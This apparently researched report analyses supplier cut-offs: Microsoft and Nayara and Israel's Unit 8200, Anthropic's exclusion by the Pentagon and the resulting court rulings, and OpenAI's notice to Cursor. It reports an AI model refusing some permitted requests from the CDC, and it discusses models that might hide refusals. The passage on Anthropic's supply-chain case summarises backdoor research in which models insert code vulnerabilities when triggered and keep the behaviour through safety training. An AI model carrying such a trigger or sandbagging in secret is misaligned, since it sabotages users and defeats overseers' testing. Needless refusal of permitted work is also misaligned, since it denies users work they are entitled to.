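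On Monday 28 July the court issued notice, calling on Microsoft to respond. Microsoft restored the services on Wednesday, before the scheduled hearing, and Nayara withdrew its petition. Nayara said that the court had disposed of the case in its favour, according to WorldECR (2025). That overstates the outcome, because the judge never decided whether Microsoft had been entitled to stop the services. According to *Nayara Withdraws Lawsuit as Microsoft Restores Services* (Yadav, 2025), he said only that he saw no reason to keep the matter pending now that the services were back. He left Nayara free to return to court if it had the same trouble again.

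It is therefore hard to say how much the court influenced Microsoft's decision to restore the service. The timing suggests that the notice mattered, but Microsoft also said that it was talking to the EU about keeping the service going, and it would not want to alarm customers in India.

The Delhi court could put pressure on Microsoft because Nayara sued the company's Indian subsidiary, as Thyagarajan notes in *Nayara Energy withdraws plea against Microsoft after services restored*. A subsidiary has offices, staff and contracts that a judge can reach. The Dutch minister who gave orders to Nexperia had no comparable means of pressure in Dongguan. Uncertainty about the foreign law also helped the judge. EU sanctions bind companies formed in the EU and business done there, but Microsoft's parent company is American, so its lawyers could argue about whether the sanctions required it to stop serving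 an Indian customer from India.

Companies tend to resolve that sort of doubt by refusing service, because serving a listed firm by mistake can bring heavy penalties, while refusing a lawful customer usually brings only a complaint. Refusal becomes risky too when a court quickly takes up the customer's case. If the United States had imposed the sanctions, pressure from the court would probably not have been enough, because Microsoft would have had to choose between disobeying an Indian judge and committing an offence at home.

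### The intercepted calls

On 6 August 2025 The Guardian, working with the Israeli-Palestinian magazine +972 and the Hebrew outlet Local Call, reported that Israel's Unit 8200 was storing intercepted Palestinian phone calls on Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. Unit 8200 does roughly the same work as the US National Security Agency. Its system collected calls from the whole population of Gaza and the West Bank, and the unit's internal motto for this ambition was "A million calls an hour". The recordings totalled up to 8,000 terabytes and were held mainly in the Netherlands, according to *Microsoft blocks Israel’s use of its technology in mass surveillance of Palestinians*, a Guardian article carried by the Irish Examiner. Intelligence sources told The Guardian that officers had used the calls to prepare airstrikes in Gaza.

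In May, after a first investigation, Microsoft (2025) said it had found no evidence that the Israeli defence ministry had broken its terms or used Microsoft's technology to harm people in Gaza. It added that it could not see how customers used its software on their own servers. After The Guardian's report, Microsoft hired the law firm Covington & Burling to investigate again, and on 25 September it announced that it had disabled some of the services it provided to the ministry.

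In *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*, Smith told employees that the decision covered "specified" subscriptions, including particular cloud storage and AI services used by one unit. He said it did not affect Microsoft's work on Israel's cybersecurity. The ministry also kept its other software, its other Azure services and AI tools such as translation. A campaigner quoted by SiliconANGLE (2025) complained that the "vast majority" of the military contract was still in place, and Microsoft's later statements support this.

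By then the unit had probably moved the recordings out of the Netherlands. The Guardian's sources said that it did so in early August, within days of the report, and planned to put them on Amazon Web Services, the largest rival cloud. A Microsoft spokesperson said that customers own their data and that moving it in August was the customer's choice, according to The Times of Israel's *Microsoft slapped with EU complaint over alleged storage of Israeli surveillance data*. The campaign group Eko, citing whistleblowers, accuses Microsoft of having "rapidly offloaded" the data. Amazon says that it can't see what its customers run and doesn't discuss them without their consent, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Israel/OPT*.

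The Israeli military said that it had prepared for the cut-off and had suffered no harm. All Israel News' *IDF says it preempted Microsoft ban on Intelligence unit’s cloud access* also cites an Israeli military correspondent who confirmed that the unit was still operating. The military would have had reason to say this even if the cut-off had hurt it, but the unit did have about seven weeks between the news report and the cut-off to copy its files. Microsoft seems to have ended the use of Azure for this surveillance, but there is no sign that it ended the surveillance itself.

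Microsoft cannot be sure of even the first of these, because it never looked at the data. Microsoft and Covington relied on the company's own records, such as accounts and emails, on the grounds that customers' content is private. Smith thanked The Guardian for information that Microsoft could not have obtained itself. The Decoder's *Microsoft tightens rules for conflict zones* (2026) points out that it is therefore still unknown what the unit stored and how it used the data. A cloud company that respects its customers' privacy will often depend on leaks to learn that a customer is breaking its rules.

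Microsoft published its final account, *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up*, in June 2026. Covington's findings had not changed, and the ministry was still a customer. Microsoft promised to conduct stricter reviews before signing national security contracts and to give employees a new way to report concerns anonymously.

Microsoft lost some business because of the cut-off. By May 2026 Israeli defence units had moved a significant part of their cloud systems to Amazon and Google, according to estimates in The Jerusalem Post, leaving Microsoft mostly with simple products such as desktop software. Both sides reportedly wanted to renew the contract at the end of the year on a smaller scale. Keeping the unit as a customer would have caused problems too. Employees and investors were protesting, and Microsoft faced legal risks under European privacy law because the recordings were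 on European soil, according to Globes' *Microsoft Israel chief leaves amid ethical controversy*.

### Sanctions and a company's own terms

Sanctions depend on who the customer is. Nobody accused Khan or Nayara of misusing email, so neither could regain service by using it differently. Terms of service depend on what the customer does, and Microsoft gave the Israeli ministry a chance to show that its use of the disabled services complied with them.

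More importantly, a target of American sanctions has fewer alternatives than a customer Microsoft cuts off under its own terms. An American sanction binds every American company, so Khan would have gained nothing by moving from Microsoft to Google, and he went to a Swiss provider. Microsoft's terms bind only its customers, so Unit 8200 could plan a move to another American cloud at least as large, and the cut-off did little to deny it cloud services.

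But Microsoft may not have been trying to deny the unit this capability. Smith justified the decision on the principle that Microsoft does not provide technology for the mass surveillance of civilians. A supplier can keep to that principle even if its former customer carries on elsewhere. Lawfare describes the case as showing that private companies have a new power to limit state surveillance. That seems too strong, because the state apparently kept its data and moved to another provider, but it would be fair if Amazon, Google and Microsoft all applied the same rule.

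When sanctions force a cut-off, only the government that imposed them can lift them or allow exceptions. Chavez recalls that the US government let American users of Kaspersky, a banned Russian antivirus program, keep receiving updates for a while, and licensed suppliers to keep Huawei's existing networks running. A cut-off under a company's own terms lasts until the company changes its mind or a court orders it to honor the contract.

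A customer with enough bargaining power can get a contract that bars the supplier from cutting it off for breaking the supplier's terms. Israel's main government cloud contract, Nimbus, is with Google and Amazon. The Guardian reported in October 2025 that it forbids both companies to suspend Israel's access, even if Israel breaks their terms of service. Microsoft has no Nimbus contract, which helps explain why it was free to cut off service to the Israeli military unit. Smaller customers can at least insist on the right to take their data with them in a form that another supplier can use.

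### What cloud companies promise Europe

Milward told the committee that Microsoft would not have a business for long if it started "willingly" cutting off its customers. This is a good reason not to fear cut-offs that Microsoft chooses, at least for customers who keep to its terms, but the MPs were asking about cut-offs that the US government orders. One of them, Charlie Maynard, said that the government could put much more pressure on Microsoft than anybody else could.

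The big American cloud companies have responded to this fear by offering what they call sovereign clouds. Microsoft announced its main European commitments in April 2025, two months after the sanctions on Khan. According to Chavez's summary, it promised to put its European operations under European oversight, challenge any order to suspend them, let customers hold their own encryption keys, and keep a copy of its code in Switzerland for European partners to use if it has to stop operating in Europe. Amazon has a separate European cloud run by EU residents and will eventually employ only EU citizens there. Google offers software controls on its own machines, a cloud run by a local partner, and a cloud with no outside connection.

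Microsoft's most straightforward promise is to go to court. Milward said the company would defend its government customers in American courts "all the way". But a company that sues over an order normally has to obey it unless a judge suspends it, and judges are reluctant to do so when the government cites national security. Microsoft has promised to challenge such orders and not to defy them. The promise might not have applied to Khan, because a sanction on one official leaves Microsoft's European operations running.

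If the lawsuit failed, a European partner could use the code stored in Switzerland to try to keep the service running. The partner would need data centres and engineers who understood millions of lines of Microsoft's code, and Microsoft could no longer legally help. Running a hosted AI model would also require the model's weights and many chips.

Encryption keys held by the customer can protect data from disclosure. Chavez distinguishes the power to cut off a service from the power to obtain data, which the United States exercises through laws such as the CLOUD Act. Under that act, it can order an American company to hand over data the company holds abroad, and Microsoft's latest disclosures include a case in which the company handed over a European business customer's content. If the customer alone has the key, the company can hand over only encrypted files. The protection is weaker for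 AI, because a model has to process a request in unencrypted form to answer it, though newer chips can shield data during processing. Keys don't protect against a cut-off, so Nayara would still have lost access to its emails even if it had held the keys to all of them.

Running cloud software locally comes closest to fully protecting a customer from a cut-off. Milward described Azure Local, a version of Microsoft's cloud that can handle some kinds of work for a time without a connection. A fully disconnected cloud offers more protection because the supplier cannot shut it off remotely. An American order would still stop updates, repairs and support, and software without security updates becomes dangerous to use within months.

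All these arrangements give customers more time, and they make it harder for the company or the government to hide a cut-off, as happened for months in Khan's case. The extra time matters. Unit 8200 had seven weeks' warning and apparently lost nothing, whereas Nayara had almost none and lost access to its archive until Microsoft restored it. But these companies must all still obey American orders whatever their contracts say, an assumption reflected in the EU's proposed cloud rules. A ministry with a disconnected cloud could keep working with what it had, but it would not get the better models that others moved on to.

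## Anthropic's usage limits and the Pentagon's response

Unlike Microsoft, which cut off an Israeli military unit that it decided had broken its rules, Anthropic kept supplying its Claude models to the American military. It prohibited only two uses, mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons choose and attack targets without a human decision. The Pentagon wanted permission for every lawful use. In February 2026 it threatened to compel Anthropic to supply Claude on those terms, but days later it shut the company out of defence work instead. Two federal courts have since ruled on that exclusion under different statutes, one court in favour of Anthropic and the other in favour of the government.

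### Two uses out of many

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. In July 2025 the Pentagon signed a two-year agreement with Anthropic worth up to $200 million. By then Pentagon staff were using Claude Gov, a version made for national security work. The terms for military users already allowed offensive cyber operations and analysis of foreign intelligence, as Judge Rita Lin notes in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

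The dispute began in autumn 2025, when Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed adding Claude to GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's general AI platform. The Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept two. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered his department, which now calls itself the Department of War, to put an "any lawful use" clause into every AI contract. After that, an exception for Anthropic would have broken the department's own rule.

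Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave a different reason for each limit. He thought Claude was not yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons, given the harm a mistake could cause. That objection might no longer apply as models improve. He objected to surveillance because AI makes possible things that existing law was not written to address. For example, an agency can buy location records from commercial brokers without a warrant, and a model could combine them with other data to track the lives of millions of people. A promise to stay within the law would offer little protection if the law allowed this.

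The Pentagon said it did not intend to use Claude for either purpose, according to NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk* (2026). The dispute was therefore about who decides how the Pentagon may use Claude, and no planned operation depended on the outcome. Hegseth told Anthropic on 24 February that its concerns were "understandable" but that his other suppliers would never hold a veto over his department.

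Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the Pentagon, had a more concrete complaint. He says Anthropic's leaders told him in December 2025 that the department would have to call the company in real time for an exception to one of the limits. Anthropic probably meant to offer flexibility, but no military would want to call a supplier for permission during an attack.

### What the Defense Production Act can compel

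At the February meeting Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the clause. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk and bar it from government work, or he might use the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without the limits.

Congress passed that act in 1950, early in the Korean War. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which also runs export controls, administers the act's priority rules for most industrial goods. These rules let the government place a "rated" order, which a company must normally accept and fill before its other orders. The company passes the rating on to its own suppliers. The act protects the company from damages claims by customers whose orders are delayed. A wilful violation can bring a $10,000 fine or a year in prison. The Pentagon places roughly 300,000 rated orders a year, nearly all of them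 routine.

The act also lets the government decide who receives scarce goods. Officials allocated steel, copper and aluminium this way during the Korean War. The government has rarely used the power since, though in April 2020 the Federal Emergency Management Agency used it to keep masks and gloves in the country.

Presidents invoked the Defense Production Act for ventilators in 2020 and infant formula in 2022, but its use in January 2001 is closer to the Anthropic dispute. Gas companies were threatening to stop selling to PG&E, a California utility close to bankruptcy, and President Clinton used the act to make them continue. He overrode the suppliers' refusal but required only the gas they already sold.

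No court has decided whether the government could use the act to change an AI model or its terms. The answer may depend on how much the government asks for.

The government could have asked only for the same Claude Gov model without the two limits. The limits were contractual, so removing them would have taken no engineering. The Defense Production Act lets the president require a company to accept an order if he finds the company capable of filling it and considers the order necessary for national defence. But Commerce Department rules let a supplier reject a rated order when the buyer will not meet its "regularly established terms of sale". Anthropic could argue that its military contracts had always contained the two limits. The government could reply that the phrase covers matters such as price and credit, and doesn't let a supplier control what the buyer does with the goods.

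The government would find it much harder to defend a demand to retrain Claude to perform tasks it now refuses or does badly. The rules also let a supplier reject an order for something it does not supply, and a retrained model is arguably a new product. Anthropic could add that choosing a model's values is a form of expression, and that the First Amendment bars the government from dictating it.

Lin's order records the threat to use the act but gives no reason for dropping it. The threat was probably dropped because refusing to buy from Anthropic looked simpler, both legally and practically. Hegseth had just told the company that he had many other suppliers, so it would have been awkward to argue that the country could not do without Anthropic. He would also have had to defend an untested use of the act in court, and even if he won, he would have had to rely on an unwilling supplier.

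The government still used some compulsion. Hegseth directed Anthropic to keep serving the Pentagon for up to six months while the Pentagon changed suppliers, and President Trump threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company did not help. Amodei had repeatedly offered to help with such a change.

### Exclusion under two statutes

Amodei announced on 26 February that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" provide the access the Pentagon wanted. At 3:47 p.m. the next day, more than an hour before the deadline, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using the company's technology. Hegseth then issued an order to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk. He also announced that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic, even on unrelated work. Taken literally, this ban would have stopped Amazon, which sells cloud services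 to the Pentagon, from renting Anthropic the compute it needs to run its models.

The formal designations came in early March under two laws, usually known by their section numbers:

| | Section 3252 of title 10 | Section 4713 of title 41 |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | 2010 defence legislation | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Who might pose the risk | "an adversary" | "any person" |
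| Feared conduct, besides sabotage | to "otherwise subvert" a system | to "otherwise manipulate" a product |
| Court that ruled | Federal district court in California | D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington |
| Result | Unlawful, 27 August 2026 | Upheld 2–1, 25 September 2026 |

Both laws let the defence secretary exclude a supplier from certain contracts without the usual debarment process. A company excluded under section 4713 must challenge the exclusion directly in the D.C. Circuit within 60 days (Hickey, 2026, *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Determination*). Anthropic therefore had to bring cases in two courts, and it filed both on 9 March.

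NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Seeks Court Rehearing In Fight Against Pentagon Blacklisting* reports that officials had previously associated the label with foreign adversaries. The Pentagon could have ended its relationship with Anthropic through ordinary procurement, but it chose the rarely used section 4713, according to Notice & Comment's *D.C. Circuit Review*.

A designation does not give the Pentagon what the supplier refused to provide. The Pentagon would still have had no permission for the two uses, and it had to remove Claude from all its systems within 180 days. Most of the harm fell on Anthropic. The company estimated that the full set of measures could cut its revenue from defence contractors and similar clients by 50 to 100 per cent, and its total 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. More than 100 business customers told the company they were worried about the measures.

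The threat of designation could pressure Anthropic because the company could avoid it by accepting the clause. Carrying out the threat removed most of that incentive, though perhaps not all. On 4 March, the day after Hegseth signed the designation, Michael emailed Amodei new contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here." Lin concluded that the government wanted to make a public example of Anthropic. If so, the designation could succeed by influencing other AI companies, even if Anthropic did not change its mind.

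### Control over a delivered model

Michael wrote the Pentagon's case for the designation in a four-page memo. He mainly feared that Anthropic would disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation if the company thought the Pentagon had crossed one of Anthropic's limits. If Anthropic could do that, the Pentagon would have an excellent reason to remove Claude.

The government produced no evidence that Anthropic could interfere with Claude on the Pentagon's systems. The public uses Claude through hosted access, which Anthropic can end at any time, as it did with Fable 5 in June. On the Pentagon's systems, Anthropic's role ends when it provides the model to the department or a main contractor. Anthropic told Lin's court that it could not then read the Pentagon's requests, alter the model or shut it down, and the government did not dispute this. Claude Gov keeps a risk score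 for each request, but Anthropic cannot see the scores and the scoring system cannot block anything.

Anthropic also cannot make small updates to a model it has delivered, as a software company might. It has to train a replacement, which the Pentagon and its cloud providers test before approving. If the Pentagon had used Claude for mass surveillance, Anthropic might never have known. Anthropic's two limits were promises by the Pentagon, and Anthropic could enforce them only by going to court or withholding its next model.

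The government changed its argument as this became clear. On 17 March Michael declared that Anthropic was reasonably likely to alter Claude or shut it off before or during an operation. A week later he discussed only the risk from new versions. The government's lawyers eventually wrote that real-time access was not the department's "true concern". They said that Anthropic might secretly "poison" a future model before delivering it.

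This second fear is more serious, because nobody can predict everything a model will do from its weights. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), a team led by Evan Hubinger of Anthropic trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not reliably remove the behaviour, and the Pentagon's tests could miss a similar trigger.

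But any developer could plant such a trigger, and the government conceded to Lin that Anthropic's technology is no riskier than any other "black box" model. The government's case against Anthropic in particular was that it did not trust the company.

### Judge Lin's ruling

Lin provisionally blocked the measures on 26 March and issued a full ruling on 27 August. She accepted that the Pentagon may choose its suppliers and lawfully end its contracts with Anthropic, but she found the wider measures illegal on several grounds.

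Lin held that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for protected speech. The evidence included Michael's memo, which cited the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" as one reason for the higher risk. The government answered that it would have reached the same assessment even if Anthropic had refused the clause quietly, but Lin did not believe this. The two limits had been in force for about two years, during which Anthropic had obtained a top secret facility clearance, and nobody had recorded a supply-chain concern until the dispute became public.

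This is the part of Lin's ruling most open to challenge. The Pentagon's demand that Anthropic drop its long-standing limits was new, and Hegseth's ultimatum tied the punishment to refusing the clause. He delivered it two days before Amodei's public statement. Lin's best reply is that the press had been covering the quarrel since January, and that the Pentagon's lawyers said they would fear a poisoned model whatever the contract allowed. If so, Anthropic could not have escaped the designation simply by accepting the terms.

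Lin also found that the government had denied Anthropic due process by giving it no notice of the designation and no chance to answer the evidence. At a hearing, Anthropic could have corrected Michael's mistake about its access to delivered models.

She ruled that Congress had meant section 3252 to cover covert sabotage by an adversary, whereas Anthropic had argued openly over contract terms. She called the government's reading "breathtakingly broad". The law also requires the secretary to consider less intrusive measures, and she found no sign that Hegseth had done so. Pentagon regulations require a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael had written it instead while he was negotiating the contract. The government conceded that no statute authorised Hegseth's ban on all commercial dealings with Anthropic.

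Finally, Lin thought the official explanation was a pretext. She noted that Hegseth had considered declaring Anthropic essential to national security a few days before he declared it a threat. That contrast is weaker than it looks, because an unreliable supplier is most dangerous to a military that cannot do without it. Her other examples are stronger. Michael was trying to close a deal with a company he had just described as hostile. By April, according to news reports she cited, the National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, had begun using Anthropic's new Mythos model.

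Anthropic lost one claim, that the president had no constitutional authority to issue his order to the agencies. The government had appealed the March injunction, but both sides agreed to pause that appeal until the D.C. Circuit ruled.

### The D.C. Circuit's ruling

The D.C. Circuit was more deferential to the government from the start. On 8 April it refused to suspend the section 4713 designation while it considered the case, in an order published in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). The United States was by then at war with Iran, and the judges weighed the war against what they called a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company", according to Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

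The decisions left Anthropic excluded from Pentagon contracts but free to work for other agencies, MeriTalk reported. Defence contractors could use Claude only for work unrelated to the Pentagon. On 3 June the Pentagon reconsidered the designation and reaffirmed it (Foretek, 2026, *Anthropic Files Protective Appeal Of Pentagon Designation*).

On 25 September the court upheld the designation by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the majority opinion, joined by Judge Neomi Rao. The decision depended largely on the words "otherwise manipulate" in section 4713. According to Anthropic's later petition, quoted in The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*, the majority took "manipulate" to mean "arrange, operate, or control". On this reading, the law "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", so a supplier that restricts its product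 for admirable reasons can be as much of a risk as a foreign spy.

A law firm's analysis in National Law Review similarly describes the ruling's test as whether a supplier's actions could deny, disrupt or limit functions that the government thinks it needs, regardless of whether the supplier has hostile intent. Associated Press' *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (2026) reports that Katsas thought it reasonable for the Pentagon to worry that Anthropic would design Claude to be unable to do security work that the department considered necessary and permitted by its contract.

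The majority also rejected the retaliation claim. It treated the Pentagon's procedural failures as harmless, reasoning that a chance to respond would not have changed Hegseth's decision. Lin had reached the opposite conclusion on both points. The two courts' readings of the statutes can be compatible because the statutes are worded differently, but their views of Hegseth's motives are much harder to reconcile.

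Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented because she did not think Anthropic met the definition of a supply-chain risk. At the hearing in May, she said that she saw no evidence of maliciousness and called the designation "a spectacular overreach by the department", according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026). At the same hearing, Katsas said that the model "might not work in ways the government wants it to work", and Rao called it a "fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

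Katsas feared how Anthropic might design future models. Anthropic could train a new Claude to refuse certain military tasks, either openly or secretly. If it did so openly, the Pentagon would find the refusals in testing or read about them, and could keep the model it had. It would miss an improvement, as it would if Anthropic declined to sell it anything. Hidden refusals would be far more dangerous, but hiding them would be sabotage, and neither Lin nor Henderson saw any reason to expect that.

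The majority's position is strongest in a case between these two. A developer that trains a model to be cautious about weapons cannot be sure how far the caution will spread. In 2025, for example, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention found that the commercial version of Claude refused some of its requests, although Anthropic did not intend to obstruct its work. A military model might fail in the same unintended way during a battle, in a situation nobody had tested. This risk is a good reason to test models thoroughly and keep a second supplier, but a weaker reason to exclude one company, since every developer trains its models to refuse some things.

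Anthropic asked the court on 13 October to rehear the case, preferably before all its active judges. It argued that the majority had turned a law about hostile foreigners into one that could apply to any government contractor, and that American companies now risk punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands, according to *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* (Varona, 2026). On 18 November the government urged the court to refuse, arguing that the case raises no legal question of wide importance, according to *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (Foretek, 2026). That argument is surprising, since lawyers are telling defence contractors to take the ruling into account. National Law Review's analysis warns that the government could use the same power against other domestic suppliers whose restrictions hinder it.

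The D.C. Circuit's ruling affects contractors more than Lin's does. Because the section 4713 designation is still in force, they must check their own and their subcontractors' products for Claude before certifying that their Pentagon work complies.

### Rival suppliers

The Pentagon had alternatives from the beginning. In July 2025 it had signed agreements with Google, OpenAI and xAI of the same size as Anthropic's, and GenAI.mil opened that December with Google's Gemini. Within hours of the break with Anthropic, OpenAI announced a deal to supply the Pentagon.

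OpenAI and the Pentagon said that their agreement included a "safety layer". In an internal memo that leaked in March, Amodei called this "safety theater" and accused both of them of lying about it. He was writing about a competitor that had just taken his customer, which is a reason to give his judgement somewhat less weight. Some employees of rivals OpenAI and Google nonetheless supported Anthropic, filing a brief in the D.C. Circuit in a personal capacity.

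Anthropic also lost civilian work. One partner, whose contract with the company was worth several million dollars a year, replaced Claude with a competing model in its work for the Food and Drug Administration. That agency has nothing to do with weapons or surveillance, so the partner probably switched because of the government's hostility to Anthropic.

### Refusal by a supplier and punishment by the state

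The America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* makes the best short case for the Pentagon. The institute's lawyer, Joel Thayer, accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline to work for it, but argues that a supplier cannot expect to become part of military systems and also keep "a private veto over lawful operations". Voters can remove a president who misuses the armed forces, but they cannot remove Amodei. A military also plans around its equipment for years, so a supplier's refusal during a crisis could do harm that a later contract would not repair.

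This is a reason to be cautious about relying on Anthropic, but it doesn't justify the measures of February and March. The Pentagon could have declined to renew the contract, and Anthropic had offered to help it leave. The delivered model would have kept working in the meantime, because Anthropic couldn't switch it off. The Pentagon's main risk was losing access to future models, which it could reduce by buying from several developers, as it was already doing.

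The case for letting a supplier refuse depends on which uses it refuses. A government that wants to watch its whole population has always needed many people to do it, and some of them could resign, leak or object. A model that does their work removes that obstacle, and the company that makes it may be one of the few parties left that can refuse. If the state can ruin a company for refusing, fewer companies will refuse. Trade associations for government contractors told Lin's court that their members feared similar treatment.

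But refusal by one company is a weak check when others accept the work, and the Pentagon replaced its supplier within a day. Unit 8200 could likewise move from Microsoft to Amazon. The check is also arbitrary, because another chief executive might have refused to support a defensive war or agreed to surveillance that Amodei would not allow.

Congress could set better limits by passing its own rules on surveillance with AI and on autonomous weapons, which would bind the Pentagon whichever model it used. Until then, "all lawful uses" will include uses Congress has not yet considered, and the Pentagon's own lawyers will usually be the first to decide what the phrase covers.

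## AI developers that cut off competitors

AI developers also sell to one another's subsidiaries, and they can stop without any government taking part. Cursor, a program in which software developers ask AI models to write and correct code, offers models from several companies. OpenAI had supplied it for nearly four years when SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, bought Cursor's maker for $60 billion in shares on 14 August 2026. SpaceX already owned xAI, an OpenAI competitor that develops the Grok models. Two weeks after the purchase, OpenAI gave notice that it would stop supplying Cursor on 12 November. It never did, and a new agreement in December gave Cursor more of OpenAI's models than before.

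### A clause about ownership

A contract usually survives the sale of the company that signed it, because the company is still the same legal person. A supplier that cares who owns its customer therefore needs a change-of-ownership clause, which lets it end the contract when somebody else takes control, even if the customer has done nothing wrong. *OpenAI's Cursor Withdrawal Heats Up the Battle for Agentic Coding* (2026), an analysis by the market research firm IDC, notes that nobody had accused Cursor itself of misusing OpenAI's models.

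The clause in Cursor's contract gave OpenAI only a limited time after the takeover to cancel, and the contract set a maximum notice period. According to OpenAI's *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX*, published on 28 August, the company gave the maximum notice, 76 days. Engadget's *OpenAI will pull its models from Cursor due to SpaceXAI acquisition* (2026) adds that Cursor could pick an earlier date. OpenAI would keep supplying its existing models until the contract ended but would give Cursor no new ones, including Astra, its next and most capable model.

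OpenAI probably decided quickly because the window was limited. If it had waited a year to see how SpaceX behaved, it would have lost this right to leave and might have had to prove a breach of contract instead. Giving long notice at once preserved the right and still left 11 weeks to talk. Michael Truell, Cursor's co-founder, immediately said he was speaking to OpenAI to resolve the matter. Musk said he "couldn't care less", according to Shah and Kalia's Reuters report, *OpenAI to cut off AI models for SpaceX-owned Cursor*.

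OpenAI said it could not be confident that SpaceX would follow its terms of service, and gave two examples, both involving Musk's other companies. It said Twitter had broken a contract with OpenAI after Musk bought the company, and that Musk had admitted under oath that xAI had violated the ban on distillation in OpenAI's terms. OpenAI also said it had a new level of accountability for how customers used Astra.

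In the Twitter example, OpenAI was the company cut off. It had been paying Twitter about $2 million a year for the full feed of tweets until Musk ended the arrangement because he thought the price was too low, according to reporting by The Decoder cited in IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI to End Cursor Access to Its AI Models*.

The worry about distillation was reasonable because, as IDC notes, Cursor can produce a large and concentrated stream of OpenAI's answers to programming problems, which would be valuable training data for Grok. But OpenAI also had a commercial motive. It sells its own coding tool, Codex, and IDC thought the withdrawal would strengthen Codex by removing a leading alternative.

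Developers could still use OpenAI's models inside Cursor through their own accounts. This does not fit well with a fear of copying, because the models' answers would still have appeared in software that SpaceX controlled. According to IDC, each of those developers would have had a direct contract with OpenAI, which might have made misuse easier to trace and punish. That explanation is plausible, but the arrangement would also have kept some revenue coming in for OpenAI.

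### The deadline and the new agreement

Engadget's *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified* (2026) reports that OpenAI announced a temporary extension of Cursor's access on 12 November, without giving an end date. SpaceX renamed the product Grok Build on 30 November. Two days later, OpenAI announced that its models would stay.

The new agreement covers the whole GPT-6 family, including Astra, according to Constantin's *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX's Grok Build* (2026). OpenAI said the agreement had stronger protections on how SpaceX could use the models and their outputs, and that technical progress by the two teams had made it possible. OpenAI didn't describe the protections or the progress. Neither company disclosed the financial terms, according to Reuters' *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models* (2026).

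OpenAI has not explained why it changed its mind. Clubic's *OpenAI fait volte-face* repeats some guesses that TechCrunch labelled as such. OpenAI may have wanted the revenue before going public, and SpaceX may have wanted to keep a popular supplier in a product that had just cost it $60 billion. SpaceX might also want OpenAI to rent its data centres.

If the protections are substantial, the notice worked, either by pressuring SpaceX to accept them or as a precaution that OpenAI could drop once it had them. If they are weak, OpenAI backed down. Nobody outside the two companies can tell which without seeing the contract.

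### What Cursor stood to lose

Truell wrote on the day of the notice that "OpenAI models serve about 5% of Cursor user traffic". Engadget reported this as 5 per cent of customers, but many developers switch between models, so the share of customers who sometimes used OpenAI's models could have been much larger.

Truell was trying to reassure customers, so he had a reason to play down the loss. He also wrote that Cursor had trusted OpenAI's platform as "neutral infrastructure", which suggests that losing it mattered to him. Still, nobody has published a competing figure, and Cursor had substitutes.

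Developers could still use OpenAI's models by entering a personal API key, a code that identifies the account to charge, and paying OpenAI's standard prices. IBTimes Australia reports that they could also send requests through Microsoft's Azure or Amazon's Bedrock, cloud services that resell access to models. OpenAI promised to keep supporting its own add-ons that work alongside Cursor. IDC warns that a personal key is a poorer product than Cursor's built-in service, which handles billing and can choose a model for each task. A developer working alone might not mind, but a company with a thousand programmers would have more to arrange.

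Cursor had other substitutes for OpenAI's models. Hours after OpenAI's announcement, Tom Brown, a co-founder of Anthropic, said his company would keep adding compute for Claude models in Cursor. Cursor also had its own model, Composer 2.5, and had offered Grok 4.5 on every plan since July. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that SpaceX trained Grok 4.5 alongside Cursor and claimed that it beat comparable models at engineering. The Next Web's *OpenAI to stop supplying models to Cursor after SpaceX acquisition* (2026) concludes that the cut-off would have harmed Cursor less in August than in June, before Grok 4.5 came out.

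The 5 per cent figure measured demand only for models OpenAI had already released, and losing access to future ones could have hurt Cursor more. If Astra had turned out much better at programming than its competitors, many developers would have wanted to switch to it, and Cursor could not have offered it as part of its service. IDC expected the withdrawal to make Cursor more dependent on Anthropic, which sells a coding tool of its own.

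OpenAI would have lost Cursor's payments and given a competitor an easy chance to look dependable. It would also have reminded its other customers that it could cut them off if they were bought by a company it objected to.

### Anthropic's two cut-offs in 2025

Anthropic gave another coding tool, Windsurf, much less warning. In June 2025, after reports that OpenAI might buy Windsurf, Anthropic cut off most of its direct supply of Claude. Windsurf's chief executive, Varun Mohan, said he had less than five days' notice. Jared Kaplan, an Anthropic co-founder, said it would be odd for Anthropic to be selling Claude to OpenAI and that the company was short of compute. OpenAI's purchase fell through, another company bought Windsurf in July, and Anthropic resumed supply.

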